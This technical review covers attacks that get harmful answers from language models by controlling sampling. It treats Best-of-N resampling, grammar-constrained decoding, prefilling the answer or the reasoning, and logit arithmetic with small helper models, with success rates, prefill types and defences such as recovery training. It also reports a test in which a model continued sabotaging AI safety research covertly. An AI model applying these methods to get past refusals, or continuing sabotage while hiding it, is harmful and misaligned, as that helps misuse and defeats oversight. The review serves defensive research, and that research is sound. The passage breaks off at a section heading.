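If one try produces a harmful answer with probability $p$, then $n$ independent tries produce at least one with probability

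$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is 0.1 percent, at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds about 63 percent of the time. In bits, this difficulty is $-\log_2 p$, the amount of selection the adversary must supply. Each bit halves the range of possible answers, so about ten bits single out one answer in a thousand.

| Chance per try | Bits of selection | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
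| 10% | 3.3 | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 693 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 19.9 | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

The bits also have an exact meaning as a distance. Let $A$ be the set of harmful answers. Someone who samples until an answer falls in $A$ ends up drawing each $y \in A$ with probability $P(y)/p$ instead of $P(y)$, so the KL divergence from the model's own distribution is

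$$\sum_{y \in A} \frac{P(y)}{p} \log_2 \frac{P(y)/p}{P(y)} = -\log_2 p$$

Safety training that makes a harmful answer ten times rarer therefore adds 3.3 bits, and an adversary who samples repeatedly needs ten times as many tries. Other kinds of control over the loop can supply those 3.3 bits with far less computation.

Separate runs on one prompt are independent as long as their random numbers are. The formula is more often wrong because $p$ differs between requests. Suppose nine requests in ten have $p = 0$ and the tenth has $p = 1$ percent. Then 1,000 tries per request will break about 10 percent of the requests, but the formula gives 63 percent if we use the average $p$ of 0.1 percent. Using an average $p$ can overstate the share of requests broken but never understate it.

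Small tests, by contrast, can underestimate the risk from repeated sampling. If 100 tries at a request all fail, the tester can rule out values of $p$ above about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. But if $p$ is just below 3 percent, at least one of 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed.

Repeated attempts also have to differ from one another to help an attacker. Suppose $M$ answers are stored, of which $k$ are successes. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact formula for the chance that $N$ of them, picked at random, include at least one success: $1 - \binom{M-k}{N} / \binom{M}{N}$. This is an attacker's real chance only if randomness in the prompt or the target system made the stored answers distinct attempts.

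The other requirement is a judge that can recognise success. Suppose $p$ is 0.1 percent and the judge catches every harmful answer but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Then only about one in eleven flagged answers is a real success. With more tries, the reported success rate climbs towards 100 percent even if $p$ is zero.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without changing the wording, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models locally. With one try per request, they found no successes using any of three automatic judges. With 100 tries, they found at least one success on 100 percent of requests using a search for refusal phrases, 80 percent using a trained classifier, and 50 percent using a larger language model with a scoring guide. An informal reading by hand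 gave about 42 percent.

An adversary who samples many responses also needs a way to choose among them. Anyone can tell an answer from a refusal, but someone who doesn't know whether a technical procedure is correct can't pick out the correct version. If they use an expert or a stronger model to choose, part of the resulting capability comes from outside the attacked model. Repeated sampling is therefore better at getting past refusals than at getting correct answers to hard questions.

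### Best-of-N: varying the prompt as well

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a jailbreak, a technique for getting an answer that a model would normally refuse. Using only a text box, the attacker submits the same request repeatedly, each time randomly changing surface features such as capitalisation but keeping the meaning readable.

With up to 10,000 tries at each of 159 requests, the attack succeeded on 89 percent of them against GPT-4o and 78 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. When each request was sent to Claude once, unchanged, 0.6 percent succeeded. The team checked every flagged answer by hand, which makes these figures more reliable than most.

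Most of the attack's success came from varying the prompt rather than resampling the same one. With 500 tries, varied prompts succeeded on 68 percent of requests with Claude and 56 percent with GPT-4o, while resampling an unchanged prompt succeeded on roughly 19 and 3 percent. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the final success rate by between 0.7 and 28 percentage points, depending on the model, so fixing the temperature gives a provider only limited protection. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again at temperature 1, the prompts produced harmful answers only 15 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the model.

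A developer can try each request far fewer times than a determined attacker can, so it helps to know how the attack success rate (ASR) grows with the number of tries, $N$. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, $-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$. From the first 1,000 tries, they predicted the final success rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, though they tended to underestimate it for the most vulnerable models.

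The power law is puzzling at first, because the chance that any single request survives, $(1-p)^n$, falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) asks where it comes from. It can come from averaging over requests of different difficulty. If $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters $a$ and $b$, the expected share of requests that survive is

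$$\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^n] = \frac{B(a, b+n)}{B(a,b)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\, n^{-a}$$

where $B$ and $\Gamma$ are the standard beta and gamma functions. The exponent $a$ depends on how many requests have a $p$ very close to zero, which is exactly what a small test measures worst. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used a Beta model to predict success after 1,000 tries from 100 samples. Their average error was 1.66, against 12.04 for a baseline method.

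Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is fixed. In tests of two small Qwen models on 400 requests, with up to 10,000 variations each, it kept rising with the number of tries. A power law fitted to a small test would then underestimate a patient attacker. Biroli's alternative gives each request $b$ and variation $a$ a success probability of

$$p_{b,a} = \min\left(1,\ e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\right)$$

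The term $\alpha_b$ is a barrier that is fixed for each request, and $\eta_{b,a}$ is a barrier that changes with each variation. This model, fitted on up to 100 variations, predicted the surviving share at 10,000 variations more accurately than the Beta model did.

Temperature lowers only the second barrier. With the average $\alpha_b$ that Biroli fitted for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a variation that works 0.1 percent of the time at $T = 1$ would work about 0.5 percent of the time at $T = 1.5$. Raising the temperature would supply a little over two of the ten bits. The absolute numbers may be unreliable, because human checkers confirmed only 14 percent of the answers that the main automatic judge flagged as harmful. They confirmed 79 percent of a stricter judge's flags, and the fitted model's predictions remained accurate under that judge too.

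### Jailbreaks as inference-time alignment

Developers can improve a model's answers without retraining it by sampling several and keeping the one that a reward function scores highest. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, treat a jailbreak as the same procedure with the reward reversed. A helper model $\rho_0$ writes additions $q$ to a harmful request $x$, and the reward $R(x,q)$ is higher when the target model is more likely to comply. The adversary looks for a distribution $\rho$ over additions that solves

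$$\max_\rho\ \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \rho}[R(x,q)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the additions must resemble ordinary text. The solution is $\rho^*(q) \propto \rho_0(q)\, e^{R(x,q)/\beta}$, the same form that appears in training on human preferences. Sampling from it directly is hard, so their method, LIAR, draws $N$ additions from the helper and keeps the best.

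They prove that LIAR falls short of the best possible attacker $\rho^*_{\text{unsafe}}$ by at most

$$\tilde{\Delta} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*_{\text{unsafe}} \,\|\, \rho_0)}{N-1}$$

The gap shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, but $\tilde{\Delta}$ doesn't measure harm. The proof replaces the reward with $\log F(R)$, where $F(R)$ is the addition's percentile rank among everything the helper might write. If there are no ties, the best of $N$ draws has an average log-rank of exactly $-1/N$, whatever the target model is. Repetition is therefore guaranteed to find one of the helper's better additions, but the attack still fails if the target refuses even the best of them.

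The measured results are therefore more informative than the bound. The helper was GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, which is far too weak to have supplied much dangerous knowledge. Averaged over six small target models, LIAR succeeded on 33 percent of requests with one try, 60 percent with ten and 79 percent with 100. On larger models, LIAR with 100 tries succeeded on 96 percent of requests for Llama 3.3 70B and 37 percent for GPT-4.1. But Beetham and colleagues counted an answer as a success if its opening contained no refusal phrase. The same kind of test gave Nguyen and colleagues a success rate of 100 percent, when a reader found only 42 percent.

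Their data also show why a single $p$ is a poor model. One setup against Vicuna-7B succeeded on 12.6 percent of requests with one try. If every request had that $p$, ten tries would succeed on 74 percent of them, but the measured figure was 53 percent.

The paper also proposes a measure of how well a model would resist, called Safety-Net. It is the gap in unsafe reward between a fully unsafe model and the best unsafe model that stays close to the safety-trained one:

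$$\Delta_{\text{sn}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*_{\text{unsafe}}}[R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*_{\text{algo}}}[R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,y)]$$

A large gap means that an attacker who starts from the safety-trained model $\pi^*_{\text{safe}}$ remains far from full misuse. The theory gives only an upper limit on this gap, the range of $R_{\text{unsafe}} - R_{\text{safe}}$ over all answers, and a high limit doesn't prove that the gap is large. To estimate the limit, Beetham and colleagues generated ten additions to each request and compared how likely the target was to begin by agreeing with the best and the worst of them. Models with higher scores tended to resist attacks better, but Pythia-7B scored fairly high and was among the easiest to break. Safety-Net might help a developer compare versions of one model during training, but it's too rough to support a safety claim.

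### Making repetition expensive

Placing a reminder to behave safely around the request cut LIAR's success rate after 100 tries from 97 to 60 percent on Vicuna-7B and from 80 to 33 percent on Vicuna-13B. The attacker can still keep trying, however.

A service can also filter outputs. If the filter misses a random share $m$ of harmful answers, the chance of success per try falls from $p$ to $pm$, which adds $\log_2(1/m)$ bits to the attack. With $p$ at 0.1 percent and $m$ at 1 percent, the adversary needs 16.6 bits, or about 100,000 tries for a 63 percent chance. If the misses aren't random, an adversary who finds a style of answer that the filter always misses needs only ten bits again. Rate limits and account bans restrict $n$ directly, and Beetham and colleagues acknowledge that strict limits can make their attack impractical. A thousand failed requests about one dangerous subject are also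 conspicuous in the logs.

Someone with the weights faces none of this. Generating a thousand answers of 500 tokens each takes half a million tokens, which is a small job for a machine that runs the model comfortably. The only remaining protection comes from the probabilities in the weights, and Biroli points out a trade-off there. If two models have the same average barrier, the one whose barriers vary more takes fewer samples to break on its easy requests but more on its hardest. A developer who worries mainly about a few catastrophic requests might accept that, provided those requests have the high barriers.

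### Output formats that leave no room for a refusal

Software that calls a model often needs the answer in an exact format, such as a form with fixed fields. Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees the format by masking, at each step, every token that would according to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) provably lead to output outside a given grammar. If $V_G$ is the set of tokens still allowed, the sampler draws from

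$$p_G(v) = \frac{p(v)\, \mathbb{1}[v \in V_G]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{u \in V_G} p(u)$$

When the grammar allows no refusal, the probability of a refusal is exactly zero, however strongly training favoured it. The mask supplies $-\log_2 Z$ bits at each step, where $Z$ is the probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. If 99.9 percent of the probability was on tokens that begin a refusal, masking them supplies about ten bits in one step, without repeated sampling or a judge. The mask doesn't favour harmful text, though, so the model may fill the format with something harmless or useless.

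Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, tested grammar constraints on ten models with 502 requests for malicious code. They used ordinary constraints that required the output to be program code and contained nothing harmful. The average attack success rate rose from 55 to 82 percent on five models run locally, and from 22 to 67 percent on five models behind commercial APIs. On a stricter test of whether the code did what was requested, the rate rose from 37 to 55 percent on the local models and from 11 to 37 percent on the API models. They attribute the increases to safety training that teaches models to refuse in ordinary sentences, which the constraint rules out.

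Multiple-choice questions can have a similar effect. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) found that refusals often weakened across 14 models when every option was unsafe. Adding a refusal option or a safety reminder helped several of the more capable models. An application's designer can easily add a refusal option, but an adversary who writes the answer options will leave it out.

Training can teach a model to respond safely within a format that an attacker imposes. Zhang and colleagues trained three models to prefer a refusal when the attacker's grammar allowed one, and otherwise to write varied, harmless code unrelated to the request. With the grammar applied, this training cut attack success on one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 83 to 6 percent, while ordinary refusal training on the same requests left it at 77 percent. Variety matters because an attacker can forbid a fixed safe reply.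 When another model spent up to ten rounds revising the grammar to exclude the harmless code, attack success stayed below 13 percent on all three models.

The training lowered Llama 3 8B's average score on ordinary programming tasks from 54 to 47 percent, while the other two models' scores changed by about two points. All three models are small, and the tests covered only malicious code. The defence addresses only this kind of control, so a downloader could still use fine-tuning instead.

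API providers can inspect the grammars that customers submit, but harmful intent may not be visible in any one part of a request. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that spreads the intent across the prompt and the grammar. It still succeeded 75.8 percent of the time against a guard that examined both together. A filter on the finished answer should have a better chance of catching the attack, because the answer combines the parts in one text.

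## Writing the start of the model's answer

A grammar constraint blocks refusals by forbidding the tokens they need. Prefilling is a simpler method, in which whoever runs the loop writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. Programmers use prefills harmlessly, for example to make a reply start in the right data format. An attacker uses one to start the answer to a harmful request as though the model had already agreed.

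Let $x$ be the request and $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ the $k$ tokens that the attacker writes. The model samples every later token from

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}, y_{k+1}, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad t > k$$

The weights, the sampler and the request all stay the same. To see what the attacker gains, split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ after its first $k$ tokens:

$$p_\theta(h \mid x) = p_\theta(h_{\le k} \mid x)\; p_\theta(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

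A prefill sets the first factor, the probability of a compliant opening, to 1. If safety training has reduced that probability to one in a million, an attacker would otherwise need around a million samples to get such an opening, so typing it supplies about 20 bits of selection. Success then depends on the second factor, the probability that the model keeps complying after that opening, which refusal training may have barely changed.

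### The shallow-alignment account

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes a model's first few output tokens. In the extreme case, a trained model would have zero probability of producing the first token of a harmful answer, so it would look perfectly safe in ordinary tests, but it would be certain to complete the answer once that token was in place.

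Qi and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, two small models available both with and without safety training, on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained versions opened with one of a few stock refusal phrases in about 96 percent of their answers. The researchers then wrote a refusal phrase at the start of the answers from the versions without safety training. With the most effective phrase, harmful answers fell from 69 to 2 percent for Llama and from 85 to 1 percent for Gemma. A few words of refusal made these versions almost as safe as the safety-trained ones, so safety training could get most of its reward by teaching just those words.

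To check whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the same requests, then compared the trained and untrained models' next-token predictions at every position in those answers. The KL divergence between their predictions was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues plausibly suggest two reasons. People who write example answers don't naturally start helping with a bomb and then refuse. Later training rewards or penalises the model's own answers, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that training would need to penalise.

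When the safety-trained Llama was prefilled with the start of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content for 42 percent of requests after 5 tokens, 52 percent after 10, and 57 percent after 40. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens. This matters because a 40-token prefill already contains part of the harmful answer, written by the attacker.

The same account helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. Six training updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88 percent, and changed the predictions for the opening tokens most. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones, a similar attack raised the rate to only 5 percent. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers could add this penalty, but someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it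 themselves would leave it out.

These models are old, but recent work such as *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as an established property of current models. Shallow alignment describes what models output, though, and their internal activations look less shallow. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked one internal signal associated with refusal and another associated with harmfulness. Both weakened as a prefill went on. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level of a harmless request, while the harmfulness signal stayed above that level and remained detectable as the model continued writing. The model still represents the text as harmful after losing most of its tendency to refuse.

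### Fifty open-weight models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, published in February 2026 by Lukas Struppek, Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the largest test of prefilling so far. They tested 50 models from six developers on ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 115 prefills, with five versions of each of 23 types. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote most of the prefills, so an attacker would need little skill to produce similar ones.

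Two grading models had to agree that an answer gave strong, usable help. Neither grader saw the prefill, so an attack couldn't score well on the attacker's words alone. If $S(r,a,v)$ is 1 when version $v$ of type $a$ succeeds on request $r$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of requests, the study's two success rates are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r} \max_v S(r,a,v), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r} \max_{a,v} S(r,a,v)$$

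The first describes an attacker who picks the most effective type and tries its five versions. The second describes one who tries all 115 prefills on every request. Since 115 tries would sometimes succeed through repeated sampling alone, the team also sent each request 115 times with no prefill.

The best single type succeeded on 74 percent of requests with GLM-4.7 and on more than 90 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. With all types allowed, the success rate approached 100 percent for nearly every model. The main exception was the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, at 75 percent.

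The no-prefill baseline shows that prefilling accounts for more of the attack's success on some models than on others. Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most reliably without a prefill, so their results show its effect clearly. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83 percent of requests after 115 tries without a prefill, so adding one could raise that rate only a little. Repeated tries also easily drew harmful answers from most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models.

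Larger models were generally no safer. Within most families, attacks succeeded about as often at every size, and in one Qwen3 family the larger models were easier to attack. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training data and methods probably matter more than the number of parameters.

The type of opening made a large difference. These are averages over six recent models:

| Type of prefill | Average success |
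| --- | --- |
| Imitation of an internal system message | 73.7% |
| Invented scholarly reference on the topic | 67.5% |
| Signal that an instruction sequence continues | 67.3% |
| Agreement that names the request | 47.1% |
| Generic agreement | 19.6% |

Prefills that disrupted the text, for instance by reversing it, also did badly. The last row fits poorly with the simplest version of the shallow-alignment account. If safety training affected only the first few tokens, a generic agreement should get past it about as well as anything else. Recent models seem to recover from the most obvious openings, perhaps because their developers trained them to, but not from openings that change what kind of text they appear to be writing.

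Both graders were automatic, though a manual check found few errors. Nobody verified that the harmful answers were factually correct. Most requests also asked for general information rather than help with a specialised technical problem, so the results are better evidence about refusals than about practical help with a weapon.

### Prefilling the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer, so an attacker can write the start of either one. Struppek and colleagues wrote the start of the reasoning for most of the reasoning models they tested. Successful attacks usually produced the harmful content in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning typically contained well-organised instructions. That seems right for anyone who runs the model locally and can read all its output, but a service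 that hides the reasoning would show its customers only the refusal.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B resisted this attack better than most models, giving harmful answers to 25 percent of requests even when the attacker could try every type of prefill. It usually explained briefly why the request was disallowed, then refused. But this resistance depended on the reasoning stage, which an attacker who runs the inference loop can skip. When the attacker left that stage empty and prefilled the final answer instead, success rose to at least 99 percent.

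Skipping the reasoning step made GPT-OSS 120B less accurate. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 96 percent without a prefill, and almost every prefill combined with empty reasoning lowered that score by between 10 and 54 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average drop was about 15 points. Qwen3-Next, which kept its reasoning, lost little or no accuracy with most prefills. The drop would matter to an attacker who needs several correct steps of reasoning, but may not matter to one who wants recalled facts.

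A prefill tailored to the model avoided most of this loss. Struppek and colleagues noticed that GPT-OSS tended to begin with a short safety analysis, so they wrote a prefill in the same style, stating that the request was acceptable. This succeeded on 92 percent of requests and produced longer answers, and the loss on MATH-500 shrank to about 5 points. With Qwen3-Next Thinking, a similar imitation succeeded 55 percent of the time, or 84 percent when it also ended the reasoning early. The best general type of prefill succeeded 32 percent of the time.

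The team also compared the prefilled answers with those of abliterated copies, which are models edited to remove their refusals. A judging model preferred the prefilled answers in 87 percent of comparisons for GPT-OSS, but preferred the abliterated copies' answers in 86 to 92 percent for the two Qwen3-Next models. A high attack success rate can therefore hide differences in how helpful the answers are.

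### Prefill in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system cards, the reports of test results it publishes with each major model, distinguish two kinds of prefill. In a partial-turn prefill, the attacker writes an unfinished answer for the model to complete, as in the attacks above. In a full-turn prefill, the attacker inserts complete earlier answers in the model's voice, and the model then begins a new one. Anthropic considers partial-turn prefills more powerful, which makes sense, because a new turn gives the model another chance to open with a refusal.

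Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model's public API doesn't allow partial-turn prefill, unlike those of earlier models. The card therefore gives results only for full-turn prefill, to which Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.5.

Later models haven't improved steadily. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports as a main finding that Mythos 5 is "somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks". Fable 5 has the same weights. Anthropic ran about 2,900 simulated investigations of Mythos 5. The investigator was either a version of Opus 4.8 with reduced safety training or another copy of Mythos 5, and it sometimes inserted harmful turns. A judging model then scored what followed. Mythos 5 scored about as badly as the older Sonnet 4.6, and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus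 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefill attacks than Sonnet 4.6. The scores are average severity ratings, so they can't be compared with the success rates for open-weight models. They also don't reflect the effect of the classifiers that surround Fable 5 in normal use.

The UK AI Security Institute tested a related weakness in a pre-release version of Mythos 5. It gave the model a record in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging AI safety research, then checked whether it would continue. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Mythos Preview and 1 percent for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It never sabotaged research in the tests without such a record. In 69 percent of the cases where it continued and the record included reasoning, its reasoning didn't match its output, which the institute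 treats as covert behaviour.

The institute cautions that models may never encounter records like these in real use. But an agent that makes one bad decision during a long task later reads its own earlier actions, so the tendency could matter even without an attacker. Anthropic describes the finding as neither fully novel nor actively dangerous.

### Defences that a host can run

A host that allows prefill can still check requests for harm. In most language models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and those before it. A prefill comes after the request, so it can't change the activations at the request's tokens. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of how prefill attacks work, therefore recommends placing the safety classifier on the prompt side.

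Other methods check for harm partway through the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into an unfinished answer, then reads the activations there. Those activations separate harmful from harmless answers far more clearly than activations at the last ordinary token, and the separation improves as the answer gets longer. J-Anchor also changes the activations. It records the refusal and harmfulness signals that the request produced before the prefill, and restores the refusal signal when it fades. Yang and colleagues report that this substantially reduces attack success for several model families, including with long prefills.

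A downloader can leave all of these out, so an open-weight developer has to train the model to return to a refusal.

### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues did this with what they call safety recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Training shows the model the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and rewards it for continuing with the refusal, even though the resulting text breaks off mid-sentence. The loss to minimise is

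$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where $x'$ is a harmless request and $y'$ the original model's answer to it. The second term keeps the model useful. Half the time $k$ was zero, as in ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

With only 256 harmful examples, this cut the success rate of prefills on Llama 2 7B from 42–57 percent to 3–5 percent. The success rate of attacks that vary the sampling settings fell from 55 to 11 percent on the same set of requests. The model's score in a comparison of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. These results are good evidence that the shallow pattern comes from how developers train models, and that they can change it.

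Newer results vary much more between models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a training method aimed mainly at attacks through the prompt, but also tests it with prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Across five models, the average success rate of these prefill attacks fell from 49.6 to 21.7 percent. Attacks on Llama 3 8B still succeeded 83.5 to 87.5 percent of the time, so the average for the other four models must have been about 6 percent. The paper concludes that some models may still need training specifically against prefills.

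Such training could teach a model to recognise only a handful of openings. *INSEP* (2026), a defence designed mainly against abliteration, tries to avoid this by training on 86 openings, ranging from formal sentences to lists, headings and blocks of code, and testing on different ones. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains on prefills built from the 23 types that Struppek and colleagues defined. It measures the attack's effect as the model's compliance rate with a prefill minus its rate without one. This difference is useful for judging a defence, but it would be zero for a model that complies with everything, so a developer needs to report both rates.

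*ShallowDefend* instead trains the model to write an assessment of the conversation and then an explicit decision, which determines how the answer continues. The effect of training, measured by KL divergence, spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. According to the paper, this removes the single weak point of a refusal prefix. That may be true against an attacker who can only write prompts, but one who controls the start of the output could also write the assessment and the decision, as the tailored prefill for GPT-OSS essentially did.

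### When the attacker adapts

The low success rates for trained models were measured with fixed sets of openings, most of them the start of a straightforward harmful answer. An attacker would look for openings that the training missed. The closest evidence on how much this helps comes from GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Thinking, the two models that had best resisted prefilled reasoning. Tailoring the prefills to these models took little work and made both much easier to break. Neither result directly tests a model with recovery training, but a developer shouldn't assume that a 3 percent success rate would stay that low against tailored prefills.

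An attack that succeeds on 3 percent of tries could succeed on up to about 95 percent of requests if the attacker samples 100 continuations of the same prefill. An attacker can also delete a refusal as soon as it appears and write another opening in its place. Struppek and colleagues leave this multi-stage version of the attack to future work.

If a model reliably returned to refusing, an attacker would have to write more and more of the answer, until they needed to know most of it already. This would help even against someone who controls the whole loop, because the remaining harm would come from knowledge the attacker supplied. The protection would last only while the weights stayed unchanged. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, although in several cases these attacks succeeded less often than on the original model.

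## Combining a model's logits with those of other models

An attacker who can edit a model's logits can use another model to correct them at every token. Unlike prefilling, this doesn't require the attacker to know how a compliant answer would begin. The correction is usually the difference between the logits of two versions of a small model, one with some extra training and one without. Adding this difference to a large model's logits, a technique called logit arithmetic, makes the large model behave roughly as if it had received the same training.

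### From cleaner text to borrowed training

Let $s$ be the large model's logits, and let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the logits of the two small models. The loop samples from

$$\tilde{p} = \text{softmax}\big(s + \alpha\,(s^+ - s^-)\big), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \tilde{p}(v) \propto p(v) \left(\frac{p^+(v)}{p^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used this rule to make models less toxic. They trained one small model on inoffensive comments and another on toxic ones. Without the correction, GPT-2 Large produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries for 52 percent of harmless prompts. With it, the figure was 13 percent, and a pair of much smaller models worked just as well.

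Subtracting the difference between the pair's logits, instead of adding it, reverses the effect. With one model trained on positive film reviews and the other on negative ones, 94 percent of continuations of neutral prompts were positive when the difference was added, and only 4 percent were when it was subtracted. An adversary could presumably take a pair built to make a larger model safer and subtract the difference to make that model less safe.

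Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, explain why the rule should work. Fine-tuning that rewards good answers but penalises distance from the base model has the same form of solution as Beetham and colleagues' best possible attacker:

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

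where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Read backwards, this means that $\log(\pi_{\text{tuned}}/\pi_{\text{base}})$ acts as a reward for any tuned model, whatever method produced it. The identity is exact for whole answers from models of one size. Emulated fine-tuning takes the ratio from a small pair, applies it to a larger base model and normalises at each token, so it is an approximation.

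In tests on three model families, a larger base model mainly improved factual accuracy, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mainly improved helpfulness. A large base model with a small model's correction achieved nearly 70 percent of the gain in factual accuracy from a large tuned model. Mitchell and colleagues also mixed the corrections from two small models, one tuned for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Whoever runs the loop can choose the balance between the two and change it during generation.

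Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, applied the rule to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, using the difference in logits between the 7-billion-parameter chat and base models. On average, this "proxy-tuning" closed 88 percent of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and its chat version. It closed about 97 percent of the gap in following open-ended instructions, but only 53 percent in school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 10 to 32 percent, compared with 52 percent for the chat version.

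### Cancelling refusal training

To attack a safety-trained model, the adversary needs a small model without refusals, the helper, and a similar small model with them, the predictor. With $\alpha = 1$, the rule becomes

$$p^*(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\; \frac{p_{\text{target}}(v)\; p_{\text{helper}}(v)}{p_{\text{predictor}}(v)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only three possible next tokens:

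| Next token | Target | Helper | Predictor | Helper ÷ predictor | Target × ratio | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.113 | 19% |
| Starts to comply | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 5.67 | 0.453 | 77% |
| Other | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 3% |

The correction lowers the probability of a refusal from 90 to 19 percent. Compliance becomes almost ten times as likely, which amounts to about 3.3 bits of selection in a single step. Doubling the correction's strength would bring the probability of a refusal below 1 percent.

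Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, tested this attack on models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. They made the helper models by fine-tuning 7-billion-parameter models on 100 harmful examples. On 520 harmful requests, the attack success rate against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model rose from 0.2 to 99.2 percent. Running the two small models added about 20 percent to the computation. In a later test on Llama 3 70B, with a different set of requests, the attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

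The attack needs no tailored opening, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as automated prefilling. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, so the ratio between the helper's and predictor's probabilities moves towards 1 as the answer gets longer, and the large model increasingly writes the answer by itself.

But the helper alone answered 96.5 percent of the same requests. GPT-4 gave the combination's answers higher harm scores than the helper's (4.07 against 3.47 on a five-point scale), which is stronger evidence that the large model contributed something. GPT-4's scores correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.47). Zhao and colleagues also point out that the combination's wording differed from the helper's, but this is weaker evidence because two answers from one model can differ in wording too.

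They also tried a defence, training the 13-billion-parameter model to make 200 harmful answers less likely. This lowered the logit attack's success rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points, compared with 20 to 40 for attacks that change the sampling settings.

### Safety training as miscalibration

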